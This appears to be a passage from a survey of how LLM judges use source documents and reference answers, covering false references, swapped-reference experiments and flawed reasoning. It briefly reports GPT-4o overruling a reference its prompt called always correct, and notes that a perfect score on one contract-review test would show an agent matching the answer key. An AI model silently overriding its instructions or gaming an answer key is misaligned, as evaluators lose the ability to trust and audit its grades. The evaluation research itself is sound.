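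Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak compared judges with and without the source document on several datasets. In one test, three judges checked 1,100 factual claims. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing document.

The source document has to be the right one. One judge made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer when given another question's passages, 12.4 with no passages, and 7.5 with the right ones. The benefit nearly disappeared on summaries of long documents, where balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700. In two sets of translations out of English, showing the judge the original text reduced the share of errors it found by 7 to 11 points. The researchers suggest that the original drew the judge's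 attention to meaning, which it judged less well because it was weaker in the translation's language.

Often the judge needs only a small part of the source. In another experiment, the judge saw only the three sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, and found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. However, false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the judge had the full source and had to cite a numbered sentence for every complaint, false complaints fell to 2.88, and the judge found almost as many errors as before.

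### A reference summary beside a news article

Many evaluators already have a reference answer for each item and could give the judge that answer instead of the source, or give it both. Kumar and colleagues tested this on FRANK, a dataset of news summaries in which people have labeled each sentence as accurate or not. They used the human-written summary that comes with each article as the reference. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in 310 other summaries of the articles, which contained 320 faulty sentences and 312 correct ones in total.

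| Shown to the judge | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without the article, the judge flagged nearly everything. Providing the article helped mainly by cutting false alarms from 80% to 31%, because the judge could now find support for sentences it had doubted. Providing the reference summary instead did not help. False alarms rose from 80% to 85%, but this may be noise, so it is safe to conclude only that the summary was no better than giving the judge no reference.

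False alarms rose from 31% when the judge had only the article to 70% when it had both. *Precision*, the share of flagged sentences that were faulty, fell from 0.739 to 0.579, which erased 82% of the improvement the article had brought.

Suppose an article reports that a town council approved a new bridge, that the bridge will cost $4 million, and that the mayor voted against it. The reference summary mentions the approval and the cost. A candidate's summary mentions the approval and the mayor's vote. Both summaries are accurate, but a judge that looks for the mayor's vote in the reference will not find it and may report the claim as unsupported.

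A judge that also has the article could look there for the mayor's vote. The FRANK results suggest that it often doesn't, since its false-alarm rate with both texts was much closer to the rate with the reference alone than to the rate with the article alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article for the relevant passage, though they present this as an interpretation and did not measure it.

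The researchers predicted both reference results before running those conditions, and two repeat runs gave nearly the same scores. But all the runs used one judge and one dataset. The absolute false-alarm rates are probably too high, because the judge read each summary three times and a complaint in any reading counted. That rule applied in all four conditions, so it probably doesn't explain the differences between them.

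### Questions with one correct answer

The same judge gave the opposite result on HaluEval's question-answering set. Each question there comes with a passage of relevant knowledge, a correct answer and a plausible false one. The reference answer raised the judge's balanced accuracy on 500 pairs of answers from 0.645 to 0.919, and the passage alone raised it to 0.852. Giving the judge both raised the score by 0.051 over the passage alone.

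The reference helped the judge more than the knowledge did, partly because the judge could pass a correct answer just for repeating the reference. It wrongly flagged only 4.4% of correct answers when it had the reference, compared with about 15% when it had the knowledge. Kumar and colleagues consider the share of false answers caught a fairer comparison, and that gap was small, at 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the knowledge. By these figures, about three-quarters of the 0.067 difference in balanced accuracy comes from correct answers.

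For the baseline of 0.645, the judge saw only the question and the answer, and it flagged 54% of correct answers. Without the question, it flagged only 20%, and its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145. The question may have prompted the judge to think of its own answer, often a wrong one, and use that as a reference. This is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording. If it is right, part of the gain from supplying the correct answer came from replacing the judge's wrong one.

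Two repeat runs of the HaluEval experiment gave almost identical scores. However, the experiment was exploratory, because the researchers had not committed to a prediction beforehand. They had done so for the FRANK comparison.

### One acceptable answer or many

Kumar and colleagues conclude from these two results that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable but hurts when many other answers would be just as good.

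A short calculation shows why. Suppose a copying judge accepts an answer only if it matches the reference, and no wrong answer matches. If a share *m* of correct answers match, the judge accepts *m* of the correct answers and rejects all the wrong ones, so

balanced accuracy = (*m* + 1)/2.

With the reference, the judge scores 1 when every correct answer matches it and 0.6 when only a fifth do. In the second case, the reference is worth supplying only if the judge would score below 0.6 without it.

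The formula roughly fits both experiments. On FRANK, the judge given only the reference left about 15% of correct sentences unflagged, so the formula gives 0.575, close to the measured 0.552. On HaluEval, the judge passed 95.6% of correct answers, so the formula gives 0.978. The measured score was lower, at 0.919, because the judge also passed nearly 12% of the false answers even though the correct one was in the prompt.

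FRANK and HaluEval differ in more than the number of acceptable answers. FRANK involves sentences within a summary, while HaluEval involves short, complete answers. A cleaner test would keep the task fixed and vary only the number of acceptable answers.

There is also evidence against the rule. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 judges choose the better of two responses to open-ended instructions, with GPT-4o's response as the reference. The reference raised the judges' agreement with human choices from 73.7% to 79.1%, averaged over five datasets. On a summarization dataset, where a reference should have hurt according to the rule, agreement rose from 71.0% to 74.5%.

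Two features of this experiment may explain the difference. First, the judges compared two responses, and a response that legitimately differs from the reference loses little if the other differs just as much. In FRANK, the judge had to decide about each sentence separately, so nothing offset the penalty. Second, a good response can help a judge choose the better of two by showing what a helpful, concise answer looks like, but it can't show that a sentence missing from it is false.

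The gain also depended on the instructions. Adding the reference to two existing prompts raised agreement by only about two points, while the larger gain came with a prompt that explained how to use the reference, for example to check facts and numbers. Stronger judges benefited less. The reference raised Mistral 7B from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama 3.1 70B only from 85.6% to 85.9%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from knowledge the judge got from a better model.

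The rule therefore seems sound for judging whether a response is correct, but less sound for choosing between two responses. When judging correctness, the danger is that the judge will treat something as an error because it isn't in the reference.

### Short answers that the reference misses

A reference can miss correct answers even to trivia questions, because the same answer can have several names and people can give it at different levels of detail. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured how often this happens in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. In a pilot with 141 answers, exact matching accepted none of the 26 wrong ones but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones (42%). By the formula above, *m* is 0.58 and balanced accuracy is 0.79.

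A language-model judge recognizes paraphrases, so it should do better, but it can still reject a correct answer that is missing from the list. Feng and colleagues had people fact-check 400 answers from EVOUNA, a dataset whose answers had already been labeled by whether they agree with the references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect were correct, while about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong. A mismatch with the references is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong than a match is that it is right.

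Their grader, FactForm, uses this asymmetry. The judge first classifies the answer by its relation to the references:

- equivalent
- more specific, such as a full date where the reference gives a year
- coarser, such as a region where the reference gives a town
- partial, where the question asks for several items and the answer gives some of them
- different.

The first two normally receive full credit. For the others, the judge reads a short note of relevant facts from Wikipedia. A separate step writes the note from the question alone, so the candidate's answer can't influence which facts the note includes. If the note is inconclusive, a coarser answer gets 0.85 and a partial one gets 0.6. In that case, the judge uses its own knowledge to score a different answer. A false statement about what the question asks cuts the score to a quarter, even if the answer matches a reference.

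One test question asks where in Australia the stage character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The references are "Moonee Ponds" and "Moonee Ponds, Victoria". One candidate answered "Melbourne". Moonee Ponds is a suburb of Melbourne, and the human annotators marked the answer correct, but exact matching and a judge that had only the references gave it 0. FactForm classified the answer as coarser than the references, found support for it in the note and gave it 0.98.

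An evaluator could also fix this reference by hand. The question doesn't specify how exact the place in Australia must be, so both the suburb and the city are correct answers. The evaluator would add "Melbourne" to the list, with a note that any address within Moonee Ponds is also acceptable. "Victoria" is true but vaguer, and the evaluator has to decide in advance whether a state is precise enough. "Sydney" is still wrong, and so is "Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Sydney", even though the latter contains a reference string. The drawback of the wider list is that a candidate with no knowledge of Dame Edna could be right by guessing a big city.

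On the EVOUNA answers, FactForm had a *balanced error* (the average of its mean errors on correct and on incorrect answers) of 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best judge given only the references. The whole advantage came from answers that the old labels marked incorrect. On answers marked correct, the reference-only judge had the lower error (0.192 against 0.244), so a complete and current list is hard to improve on. The advantage may also depend on the judge model, which was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for these figures. When Feng and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Terra instead, FactForm no longer had a lower error than reference-only judges on the answers that all of them scored, although Terra declined to score roughly a tenth of the answers under the reference-only prompts.

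### Preparing the references

The first step is to decide what counts as correct and how detailed the answer should be, and to state both in the question where possible. Asking "In which suburb of Melbourne" would have avoided the Dame Edna problem. A specialist can then write the reference or check a model's draft. Earlier experiments suggest that the two methods are about equally good.

Rubrics need the same checking. For the olympiad proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted marking schemes from the worked solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable and of high quality. That is a good rate for a draft, but finding the rest means reading every scheme.

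Editing a rubric until several judges agree on how to apply it does not replace checking their verdicts against human ones. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics in this way, without human labels, made judges agree more with one another but not with people. Judges can also agree because they were given the same material. On Thai bar-exam essays, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) put the agreement among three judges at 0.77 when they had the model answer and the grading regulation, and at 0.47 without the model answer. Human examiners with both documents reached only 0.36, but this does not show that the language models had more legal knowledge.

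To find missing variants, an evaluator can collect trial answers from several candidates and look first at those the judge rejects, since most of the mistakes will be there. Two people should check these answers independently, seeing the question and the answer but not the reference, and record a source for each decision. They should also check a random sample of the accepted answers. Feng and colleagues similarly labeled all 167 answers on which their graders disagreed and a random 233 of the other 831, then weighted the results to represent the full set.

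The trial answers should come from every candidate, because checking the rejected answers of only one would bias the list in its favor. When the list changes, the evaluator has to regrade every candidate with the new version. The trial also gives an estimate of *m*, the share of correct answers that match the reference. If *m* stays low after several rounds of additions, the question probably has too many acceptable answers to list, and a rubric or source document will work better.

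Reference answers that can change over time need a date. One EVOUNA question asks for the largest city in Ohio, and its references give "Cleveland". The largest city is now Columbus, so a judge with only the references marked a correct answer wrong. Writing the date into the question ("as of January 2026") keeps the reference valid indefinitely. If the question has to stay current, the evaluator should store the date and source with the answer and check it again before each use. Looking up the answer at grading time doesn't fully solve the problem, because the question may refer to an earlier period than the page consulted.

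Some items will remain in dispute. In the pilot, Feng and colleagues examined the references for 52 questions and found four questions ambiguous. If a question has two reasonable readings, the evaluator can rewrite it or accept an answer to either one. Where experts disagree about the substance, as they often do in law, the rubric can include separate criteria for each defensible position and give credit for the argument. Questions that nobody can settle, for example because they omit a necessary date, are best labeled undeterminable and left out of the score.

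If annotators still disagree on some labels, calculating the results more than once, handling those labels differently each time, is worthwhile. Feng and colleagues had a third person settle 44 such cases. They then recalculated the results using the first annotator's labels for all 44, using the second annotator's labels, and leaving those cases out. FactForm's balanced error ranged from 0.061 to 0.101, but it was lower than the best reference-only judge's each time.

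## What judges do when the reference is wrong

Even a careful team is likely to leave some wrong references in a large benchmark. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 answers to olympiad problems on which two judges had disagreed and found a wrong or incomplete reference in 11 cases. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because a faulty reference is a likely cause of disagreement.

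A judge with a wrong reference can *defer* to it and grade by the reference, as a copying judge would, or *override* it and grade by its own knowledge. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, judges deferred to a false solution and marked down correct physics answers because they contradicted it. In the other, which used factual questions, judges overrode a false reference and rejected answers that matched it exactly.

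### Physics answers marked against false solutions

The evidence for deference comes from a Durham University study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). Five models marked 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had written for an earlier project. The physics questions came from textbooks and from GCSE and A-Level papers, the exams that English pupils take at about 16 and 18, and most were worth one or two marks. Three human markers also marked each answer, using the question and the official answer, and the team normally took the majority mark as the standard. The answers earned 61.6% of the marks on average, and 652 earned full marks.

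Each model marked every answer with no solution to consult, with the official solution, and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering each official one in one of five ways: changing a value by a factor of ten, flipping a sign, doubling the main number, replacing a zero with another value, or swapping the multiple-choice option.

The table gives each model's average error as a share of the marks available, followed by the Spearman correlation between its marks and the human marks. The committee's mark is the mean of the five models' marks.

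| Judge | Error: no solution | Error: official | Error: false | Correlation: no solution | Correlation: official | Correlation: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.640 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.817 | 0.589 |
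| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.619 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.772 |

Seeing the official solution reduced every model's error, although part of the gain may come from giving the models the same standard as the human markers. Almost all of the improvement was on answers that deserved less than full marks. On the 652 fully correct answers, the committee's error was 0.079 without the solution and 0.084 with it. By subtraction, its error on the other 499 fell from about 0.19 to 0.08.

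One of those questions was to find the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The official answer is 2.8 × 10⁷ newtons, but GPT-3.5 gave about 4.2 × 10⁶ because it left out atmospheric pressure. Without the official solution, all five models gave GPT-3.5's answer full marks. They did the same for 12 other answers whose human mark was zero. Showing the models the solution reduced these 13 cases to 2, but the number of fully correct answers that every model marked zero rose from 9 to 12. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the solution gave the models a stricter template, which led them to reject some valid answers that were worded differently.

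Every model's error was much higher with a false solution than with no solution. In the most extreme cases, all the models gave zero to an answer that human markers had given full marks. This happened on five multi-mark questions, which included multi-step calculations and derivations. The committee's errors also had a second peak between 0.8 and 1.0, so marks close to zero were more common than those five cases suggest.

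Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models defer to the reference instead of checking the physics, but the deference seems to have been only partial. A judge that gave every answer zero would have had an error of 0.616, the average human mark, and no model came near that. On the 652 fully correct answers, the models still awarded roughly 40% to 71% of the marks on average. Some answers may have matched parts of the reference solution that DeepSeek left unchanged. The prompt also told the models to credit an alternative method if it was clearly correct, and sometimes a model may have noticed that the reference was wrong. The marks alone don't show which of these explanations apply.

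The survival of the rank order also suggests partial deference. The correlations fell, but only to between 0.589 and 0.744 for individual models. If a judge had copied the false solutions completely, it would have given zero to the correct answers and to nearly all the wrong ones, leaving almost nothing to rank. The models must have kept giving better answers more credit. (If the team correlated raw marks, some of the agreement may also come from questions with different totals, since even a poor marker tends to award more marks on a four-mark question than on a one-mark question.)

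GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers, so the correlation describes the order of one candidate's answers to different questions. It doesn't show that a ranking of candidates would stay the same if the references were wrong.

### Marked examples and essay scores

The same team tested another kind of reference on short physics essays about topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five human markers graded 60 scripts of five essays each. The models marked the essays with no guidance, with a marking scheme, and with the scheme plus five example essays and their human marks. The team removed the example scripts from the test, which left 55.

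The examples brought the models' marks much closer to the human average. The committee's average error was 13.4 marks out of 100 without guidance, 12.9 with the scheme alone and 3.2 with the examples. But its rank correlation with the human marks was close to zero in all three conditions (0.09, −0.04 and 0.03), so its marks didn't separate better essays from worse ones.

The models could have achieved the lower error by learning from the examples what marks to expect. In the prompt that Yeadon and colleagues published, the examples' marks range from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20. A judge that gave every essay a mark in that range, without reading any of them, would usually be close to the human average. With the examples, the models' marks varied less than the human marks, with a standard deviation of 4.3 against 6.1.

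However, the human markers barely agreed on how to rank the essays (the average correlation between their rankings was 0.05), so there may have been little reliable order for the models to recover. The experiment shows that marked examples can lower the error without helping models tell better essays from worse ones, but not that models are worse than people at ranking essays.

### Swapped references for factual questions

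Lee, Hwang and colleagues took up to 1,000 short-answer factual questions from each of four sets: NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (facts about particular people and things), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). For each question, they made a false reference to swap in for the original and generated two candidate answers, one to match each reference. Thirteen models then judged each answer against each reference.

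One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is "Shere Khan", and the swapped reference is "Bing Russell", an actor. This gives four pairings.

| Reference in the prompt | Candidate answer | Verdict by the reference | Verdict by knowledge of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | Incorrect |
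| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | Incorrect |

The third column always gives the required verdict. A judge's accuracy with original references is its average over the first two pairings, and its accuracy with swapped references is its average over the last two. The *accuracy gap*, which Lee and colleagues call the Reference-Polarity Accuracy Gap, is the accuracy with original references minus the accuracy with swapped ones. A gap near zero means the judge follows false references about as reliably as true ones.

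In a *random swap*, the false reference is another answer of the same type from the same dataset, as with Bing Russell. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, and the team kept it only if none of the 13 judges marked it correct. For example, for a question about what makes up Iceland, the original reference is "volcanoes" and the plausible swap is "glaciers".

The gaps were largest for random swaps on SciQ. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The table shows all 13 judges, with swapped-reference accuracy split into its two pairings in the last two columns.

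| Judge | Accuracy: original reference | Accuracy: swapped reference | Correct answers rejected under the false reference | Answers matching the false reference accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 48.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 25.6% |
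| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 96.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 68.1% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 91.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |

A judge that always copied the reference would have 100% in both of the last two columns, and one that relied on its own correct knowledge would have 0% in both. GPT-5 comes close to copying. Qwen-2.5-72B leans towards overriding the reference, since it rejected only 23.1% of the correct answers that contradicted the reference and rejected more than half of the answers that matched it.

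When the reference was false, GPT-4o rejected most of the correct answers and most of the answers that matched the reference. GPT-4.1, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-7B and the two Qwen-3 models without a thinking mode behaved similarly. These judges seem to accept an answer only when it agrees with both the reference and their own knowledge, which hardly any answer can do when the reference is false. Qwen-3-4B-think made the opposite mistake, often accepting an answer that agreed with either one.

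GPT-4o accepted over 96% of the correct answers when the reference was right and rejected 85.5% of them when the reference was wrong, so it was clearly using the reference. But it didn't treat a match with the reference as sufficient to accept an answer. Lee and colleagues describe the problem as judges disregarding the reference, which is too simple for GPT-4o.

### When judges resist a false reference

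To test whether the judges' own knowledge caused the problem, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge answered differently from the dataset and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the accuracy gap almost disappeared. The judges could evidently follow a swapped reference as long as it agreed with their own answers. The comparison is imperfect because it uses questions on which the judge's knowledge was weak or the original reference was debatable. For example, the dataset gave "separationism" as the word for separating church and state, while GPT-4o answered "secularism".

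The size of the gap also depended on how famous the false answer was. For questions about people, the team swapped in either a famous name or an obscure one, for example giving Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man. All the judges had larger gaps with famous names. A judge with a lot of knowledge about Dwayne Johnson has more reason to doubt the reference than one with none. The gaps were also smaller for facts that change quickly, where a judge's knowledge is likely to be less certain. These results fit the explanation that judges resist a false reference more when they have firmer knowledge against it.

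Larger models did not consistently have smaller gaps. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 30.4 for Qwen-2.5-32B. But GPT-5's gap never exceeded 2.8 points on any of the four sets, so some newer models can apply a false reference reliably. Most of the judges with large gaps are now old, so their figures are a poor guide to how current models behave.

Thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, affected models differently. It cut Qwen-3-30B's gap on SciQ from 49.3 to 13.8 points. Qwen-3-4B's gap fell only from 44.3 to 40.0 because the model accepted far more of the answers that matched the false reference but also stopped rejecting most of the correct ones.

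The team tried several changes to GPT-4o's prompt, but they helped only a little. The table shows the accuracy gap on SciQ in percentage points.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Explicit order to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority of several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

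Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap for random swaps on three of the four question sets and narrowed it for plausible swaps on all four. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from random swaps in which reasoning had changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one. In every case, GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, and it rejected "Bing Russell". The sample included only failures, so it shows how reasoning can cause errors but not how often it does.

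### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the conflict disappears when each pairing of answer and reference is considered separately. GPT-3.5 wrote the physics answers without seeing the false solutions, so its answers would rarely have matched them. The physics study therefore mainly tests correct answers against false references, the third pairing in the Mowgli table. The most striking failures that Lee and colleagues report are in the fourth pairing, where the answer matches the false reference.

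The two studies report similar results for the pairing they both cover, a correct answer with a wrong reference. With random swaps, GPT-4o rejected between 85.5% and 98.5% of the correct answers, depending on the question set, and GPT-5 rejected between 91.8% and 99.3%. The models differ in the fourth pairing, where the answer matches the wrong reference. GPT-5 defers to the reference, but GPT-4o usually rejects the matching answer too. An evaluator therefore has to try both pairings to learn whether a judge defers to the reference, because the first alone doesn't distinguish these behaviors.

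The pairings don't fully explain the results, because some judges in each study credited correct answers despite the false reference. Several other differences could matter, and researchers have tested some better than others.

Lee and colleagues directly tested whether the plausibility of a false reference matters. On SciQ, GPT-4o accepted 14.0% of the answers that matched a random swap and 60.5% of those that matched a plausible one. When Krumdick and colleagues edited correct references for their finance and mathematics questions so that the final answer was wrong, judges rejected many more correct answers. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not have this effect, presumably because the judges could see that it was irrelevant. Yeadon and colleagues' false physics solutions also looked like real ones, which should have encouraged judges to defer to them, but the study did not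 compare them with absurd solutions.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a worked solution persuades a judge more than a bare name does when both contain the same error. The solution might be more persuasive because it gives reasons, but it might also make the error easier to find. Krumdick and colleagues saw GPT-4o overrule a full written reference that had confused annuities with individual retirement accounts, two kinds of American retirement product. GPT-4o listed the reference's mistakes and marked the candidate's answer correct, although the prompt said that the reference was always correct. It overruled references several times, and no other judge in the study did so.

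The explanation based on the strength of the judge's belief has good support for remembered facts, but the evidence for calculations is thinner. A model may remember who Mowgli's enemy is, but it has to work out the force on the bottom of a particular pool. The physics prompts required a mark straight away, which left little room for that. When Yeadon and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step first, its error under false solutions fell from 0.369 to 0.253. We would expect this if working through the physics gave the model a firmer belief of its own. But its errors without a solution and with the official one also fell, by about 40%, so it may just have become a better marker.

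A separate DeepSeek model with built-in reasoning had an error of 0.391 under false solutions, slightly worse than the ordinary model. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that it used its reasoning to make the comparison with the solution. The difference is small and comes from one model. With thinking turned on, the Qwen models instead rejected fewer of the correct SciQ answers that contradicted a random swap, so we can't assume that a reasoning model will defer more or less than an ordinary one.

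The wording of the instructions affects the results but probably can't explain the main ones. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to use only the reference reduced its gap but didn't close it. In the physics study, the prompts with official and false solutions differed only in the solution, so the wording can't explain the difference between those two conditions. It could explain some of the difference between marking with and without a solution, because only the prompts with solutions told the model to be strict.

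*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such wording can matter. Habibullah and colleagues added a short "strict grader" introduction to the prompt for marking two computer science exams. It made the marks of 14 of 17 open-weight models badly inaccurate, and three of those models stopped grading. They traced these failures to two sentences about withholding credit, one of which told the model never to give partial credit. The physics prompt had no such rule, so its wording probably had a milder effect.

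Finally, the two studies had no judges in common, but they did use closely related ones. GPT-5 followed the reference most often in the swapped-reference study, and GPT-5.2 also had one of the largest errors in the physics study when given false solutions. Testing the same judges on the same questions, while varying the form and plausibility of the reference separately, would show how much each factor contributes.

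### What wrong references do to scores

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and 10 of its references are wrong. Candidate A correctly answers 81 of the 90 questions with correct references and 9 of the 10 with wrong ones. Candidate B correctly answers 77 of the 90 and 4 of the 10, and its answers to the other six of those 10 match the wrong references. The true scores are 90 and 81. If the judge can answer every question correctly without the reference, the reported scores depend on how it grades when its own answer conflicts with the reference.

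| What the judge does | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to the reference | 81 | 83 |
| Overrides the reference | 90 | 81 |
| Accepts only if both agree with the answer | 81 | 77 |
| Accepts if either agrees with the answer | 90 | 87 |

A judge that defers to the references ranks the weaker candidate first. This happens only if Candidate B makes the same mistakes as the references, which it might do if a similar model wrote the references or if B saw the benchmark's answers in training. If neither candidate's mistakes match the references, and both do as well on the 10 questions with wrong references as on the rest, the judge keeps the order but shrinks the gap by a tenth. A candidate that doesn't repeat the references' mistakes can't score above 90.

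Overriding the reference helps only when the judge is right. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) notes that a judge confident in a wrong answer will penalize correct ones. A judge also won't override a wrong reference written by itself or by a model with similar beliefs. Errors in model-written references are therefore riskier than random typing errors, which a judge is more likely to override.

Deferring to the reference does less damage than overriding it when the judge makes more mistakes than the references do. Suppose 5% of the references are wrong, the judge would get 20% of the questions wrong on its own, and the errors are independent. The judge is right and the reference wrong on 4% of questions (0.80 × 0.05), while the reference is right and the judge wrong on 19% (0.95 × 0.20). Deferring is therefore correct in 19 of every 23 such conflicts. If the judge would get only 2% of the questions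 wrong, overriding is the better policy. Strong models may already make fewer mistakes than the references on older benchmarks with poorly checked answers.

Even so, evaluators have a good practical reason to prefer a judge that defers to the reference. With such a judge, a wrong reference affects every candidate's grading in a known way, and the evaluator can correct the reference and grade the answers again. When a judge overrides some references without reporting it, nobody has a record of the answers it used instead.

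If a judge defers to the reference, someone has to check the reference for errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software that turned reviewers' feedback on contracts into labels. If a certain piece of text was missing from a record, the software labeled the contract compliant, even if the reviewer had described a violation. The AI agent under evaluation correctly reported that one contract lacked tax clauses required by law, but the judge followed the label and counted the answer as a false alarm.

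Another test in the same paper required the agent to report a period in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. An agent that reviewed contracts properly would always fail that test, so a perfect score on all 47 tests would be a sign that the agent had learned to match the answer key instead of reviewing contracts.

Ballon and colleagues found similar failures in mathematics. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference lists four pairs, but others work, such as 9 and 2, since 85 is divisible by 17. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every solution. GPT-5 mini, the judge, had been told to treat the reference as correct and marked the answer wrong. A second judge, Omni-Judge, accepted the answer, but for the wrong reasons.

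Some questions in the dataset were missing a diagram needed to solve them. In 28 cases, GPT-5 replied that it didn't have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27 incorrect. Each reply was reasonable, but it didn't contain the number given in the reference.

A useful way to find these errors is to have several judges also grade without the reference, then check the questions where they accept an answer that the reference-guided judge rejects. Many of those answers will be plausible mistakes, like the swimming pool calculation, so a person has to decide which are correct before changing the reference. Adding more judges with the same reference is a poor way to find these errors.

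## Grading reasoning when the final answer is already known

A correct reference answer can also mislead a judge that is meant to grade the reasoning as well as the result. A student can reach the right number by mistake, and a model can guess a result and write a plausible derivation around it. A judge with the answer key can quickly confirm the result, and may then barely check the steps. Leaving out the key doesn't prevent this, because a capable judge can solve the problem itself and compare the answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this failure, which it calls "fallacy oversight", among the known biases of judges.

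A judge that only checks whether the final answer matches the known one often gives the right verdict, since correct answers usually come from sound reasoning, but it misses every flawed solution that has a correct answer.

### A correct result from an invalid step

Suppose a question says that 16 of the 64 students in a survey cycle to school, and asks how many would cycle in a school of 600 at the same rate. A candidate writes:

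1. The share who cycle is 16/64.
2. Cancel the 6 in the top and bottom numbers, which leaves 1/4.
3. A quarter of 600 is 150, so the answer is 150.

The result is correct, but step 2 is invalid. The same method would turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2.

| What the judge checks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is 150 | Correct |
| Whether each statement is true | Correct, since 16/64 does equal 1/4 |
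| Whether each step follows from the earlier ones | Incorrect at step 2 |

A judge can therefore read every line and still miss the error. It might repair the solution by noting that dividing both numbers by 16 gives 1/4, which is true but isn't what the candidate did. Step 3 follows from step 2, so the judge should count only one error.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, measured how often judges miss such errors. They took mathematics problems with sound solutions, from grade-school to competition level, and made 1,001 flawed versions that kept the original final answer. There were four kinds of flaw:

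- **Missing premise (258 items):** the question no longer includes a fact that the solution uses.
- **Shuffled steps (259):** the steps are in random order, so some rely on results that come later.
- **Missing step (228):** the solution skips an essential inference.
- **Circular reasoning (256):** the solution asserts the answer in academic-sounding language without deriving it.

Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with a rubric and six graded examples but no reference answer. Any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. The models also solved the 861 original problems, graded the sound solutions to them, and graded 861 solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong.

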